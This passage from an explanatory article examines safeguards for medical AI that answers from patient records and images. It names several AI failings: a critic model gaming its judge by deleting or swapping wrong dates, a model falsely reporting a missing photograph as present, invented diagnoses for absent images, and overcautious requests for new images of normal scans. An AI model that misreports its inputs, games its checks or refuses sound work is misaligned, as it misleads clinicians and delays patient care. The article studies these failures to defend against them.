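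Copied sentences can still mislead. If Ana, the invented patient, asks what she takes for her blood pressure, the system can copy the entry for lisinopril, which she stopped taking in May. If she asks about strokes, it could copy a line about her mother's stroke without the heading "Family history". Showing the date, the heading and the neighbouring sentences would prevent some of these mistakes but make the answer longer.

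The method also makes some questions hard to answer. No sentence in Ana's record states that she has never had a mammogram, so the system has nothing to copy and can only report that it found no relevant entry. That is a more honest reply than "no history of mammograms". A separate program would have to calculate trends and totals.

Patients may also find the copied sentences hard to read. The only mention of Ana's blood clot is "L DVT", and many people connect a chatbot to their records because they don't understand such abbreviations. A second model can translate the sentences into plain language, but it can introduce new errors. Showing the original beside the translation at least gives Ana the exact wording to take to her doctor.

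### Letting a model correct the answer

Developers can also have a model check an answer and rewrite it before the patient sees it. Sayres and colleagues tried a simple version. Their judge model checked each answer against the rubric for using health records. If it flagged a problem, another model, the critic, revised the answer, and the judge scored it again. These were the main results for answers that used the full notes:

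| Problem flagged by the judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused chronology | 162 | 4 | −98% |
| Failure to point out conflicting data | 66 | 10 | −85% |
| Claims about the patient without support in the record | 57 | 23 | −60% |
| Failure to point out missing data | 23 | 6 | −74% |
| Advice that ignored conditions, drugs or allergies | 15 | 4 | −73% |

According to the paper's discussion, the method reduced grounding errors by 89%, but the counts in its table show a 60% reduction. Even a 60% reduction is larger than any change to the prompt achieved.

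The evidence is circular, however, because the same judge selected the answers for repair and checked the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a chronology error. The judge flags 30 of them, along with 20 correct answers. The critic rewrites all 50 flagged answers, and the judge then approves every one, so the reported reduction in errors is 100%. The true reduction is at most 60%, because the critic did not rewrite the 20 answers whose errors the judge missed.

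It could be smaller, because the critic's revision only has to pass the judge's check. If the judge flags a date, the critic can correct or delete it, and either version may pass. Deleting it leaves the patient with a vaguer answer. The critic might also substitute another wrong date that the judge misses.

Chance can exaggerate the improvement too. A judge model may score the same answer differently the second time, so an answer it wrongly flagged at first may well pass later, even if unchanged. Scoring the flagged answers again without rewriting them would have shown how much of the improvement came from this.

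The rewriting seems to have caused a few new problems. No answer failed the check for explaining the reasons for advice before the rewriting, but three did afterwards. That is a very small number, but the judge that failed those answers had approved most of the critic's work.

Sayres and colleagues say they intended the loop as a test of whether an automated process could identify and fix the errors, not as a product feature. If one could, a developer could then train the original model to avoid those errors. The experiment suggests that a model can often revise an answer acceptably once it receives a specific complaint. To find out whether the revised answers are better grounded, clinicians would need to compare them with the originals without knowing which is which, and also read some answers that the judge never flagged.

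The loop also requires the judge to reread the record for every answer, including the great majority with no flagged problem. With the full notes, this at least doubles the amount of text the system processes, and the patient has to wait longer for an answer.

### Checking that the data arrived

Ordinary software can check that an X-ray file exists, opens and belongs to the right patient, and block the question from reaching the model if any check fails. These checks add almost no overhead and would prevent a mirage after a failed upload. They wouldn't help when a user mentions "my X-ray" in conversation without attaching anything, so the model also has to be able to decline to answer.

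Asadi and colleagues argue that a grounded model should refuse to answer and ask for the missing data, but the required answer format often makes this harder. Several of their own benchmark prompts said that the model "MUST select exactly one answer", and the one for radiology questions limited replies to three words. The prompt that produced Gemini 3 Pro's invented melanomas said that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis between special tags. These instructions gave the model no approved way to report that the image was missing.

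Gurram and colleagues let models request a better image, which probably helps explain why none of the commercial models reported a lesion on a plain grey picture. This option is so easy to add that there is little reason to leave it out.

Hospital software that needs a diagnosis in a fixed field should also keep that field locked until an image has arrived. The software has to check for the image itself rather than rely on the model's report, since Claude marked a missing photograph as present in the *Hearsay* experiment.

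Making it easier for models to decline sometimes leads them to decline when they shouldn't. For example, MedScope-4B produced 12 requests for a better image of a polyp-free bowel. In a clinic, each request could cause a delay or a repeated examination.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

A file check can't detect when a model receives the X-ray but ignores it. Asadi and colleagues propose asking the question with the image, without it and in different words, then comparing the answers before showing one to the user. If the answer stays the same without the image, it probably didn't depend on the image.

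A companion study used this method with several models for heart images. The individual models produced mirages about as often as the leading commercial ones, but the combined system produced none and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The system also checked different types of data against one another, so the comparison with the missing image may not fully explain the result. The paper's summary of that study doesn't give the number of questions, and zero mirages in 50 questions would be much weaker evidence than zero in 5,000.

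The method can cause a system to withhold correct normal results. Suppose a model reads heart size perfectly from X-rays but always answers "normal" when it has no image. If 900 of 1,000 patients have a normal heart, its answers with and without the X-ray will match for all 900. A system that withheld every matching answer would withhold those 900 correct results, which are 90% of the total.

Comparing the model's answers over many patients avoids this. If the model calls 10% of hearts enlarged when it has the X-rays and none when it doesn't, it must be using the images somehow. Asadi and colleagues suggest making this comparison for each type of question. A hospital can use it to find out that a model is unsuitable for a task, but it can't show whether the model used Ana's own X-ray.

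Comparing a model's results with and without the data can mislead, even when the difference is clear. *ECG Mirage* (2026) tested whether four open models could use health records to predict which patients would be admitted to intensive care or get worse. It repeated each test with an image of the patient's own electrocardiogram (ECG), with another patient's ECG, and with no image. MedGemma 1.5 did better with the patient's own ECG than with none, so it would have passed a test that only removed the image. But it did no better with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's, so the improvement evidently came from having an ECG in the prompt, regardless of whose it was.

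Across the four models and two tasks, the patient's own ECG gave no consistent advantage. A stronger check would therefore test the model with another patient's image as well as with no image. Each version of the question requires a separate run of the model, so a system that compares four versions needs about four times as much computation per answer.

### Links to the source

The last chance to catch an unsupported claim is when the reader sees it on the screen. Many tools link each sentence to the note or test result it came from, so the reader doesn't have to search for the right passage, which is the slowest part of checking.

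A claim can link to a passage that doesn't support it. For example, a model could falsely state that Ana's doctor referred her to a dietitian because of her blood sugar, and link to the real April note about the referral. Ana would have to read the note to discover that the reason was her cholesterol. A reader who sees that the link leads to a real note about a dietitian may check no further and trust the false claim more than if it had no link.

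Links to source passages can't reveal some errors. If a summary leaves out an allergy, it has no statement about the allergy to link to a source. A claim that Ana has no history of blood clots depends on her whole record, so a link can at most list the notes the system searched.

Readers also have little time to follow links. The average summary in the audit of Epic's tool contained about 60 claims. If opening and reading each source takes ten seconds, checking them all takes ten minutes. The doctors in Stanford's pilot spent a median of 7.8 minutes on a whole discharge summary. They would have to choose which links to open, and automation bias makes them less likely to open links beside sentences that sound right.

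Software could direct doctors to the claims that a judge model flags as doubtful. That would shorten the task, but when errors are rare, most flags will be false alarms, and doctors who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking. Requiring checks only where a mistake could do serious harm, such as in current medications, allergies and the plan after discharge, may work better. A doctor could open the links for five or six such claims in about a minute.
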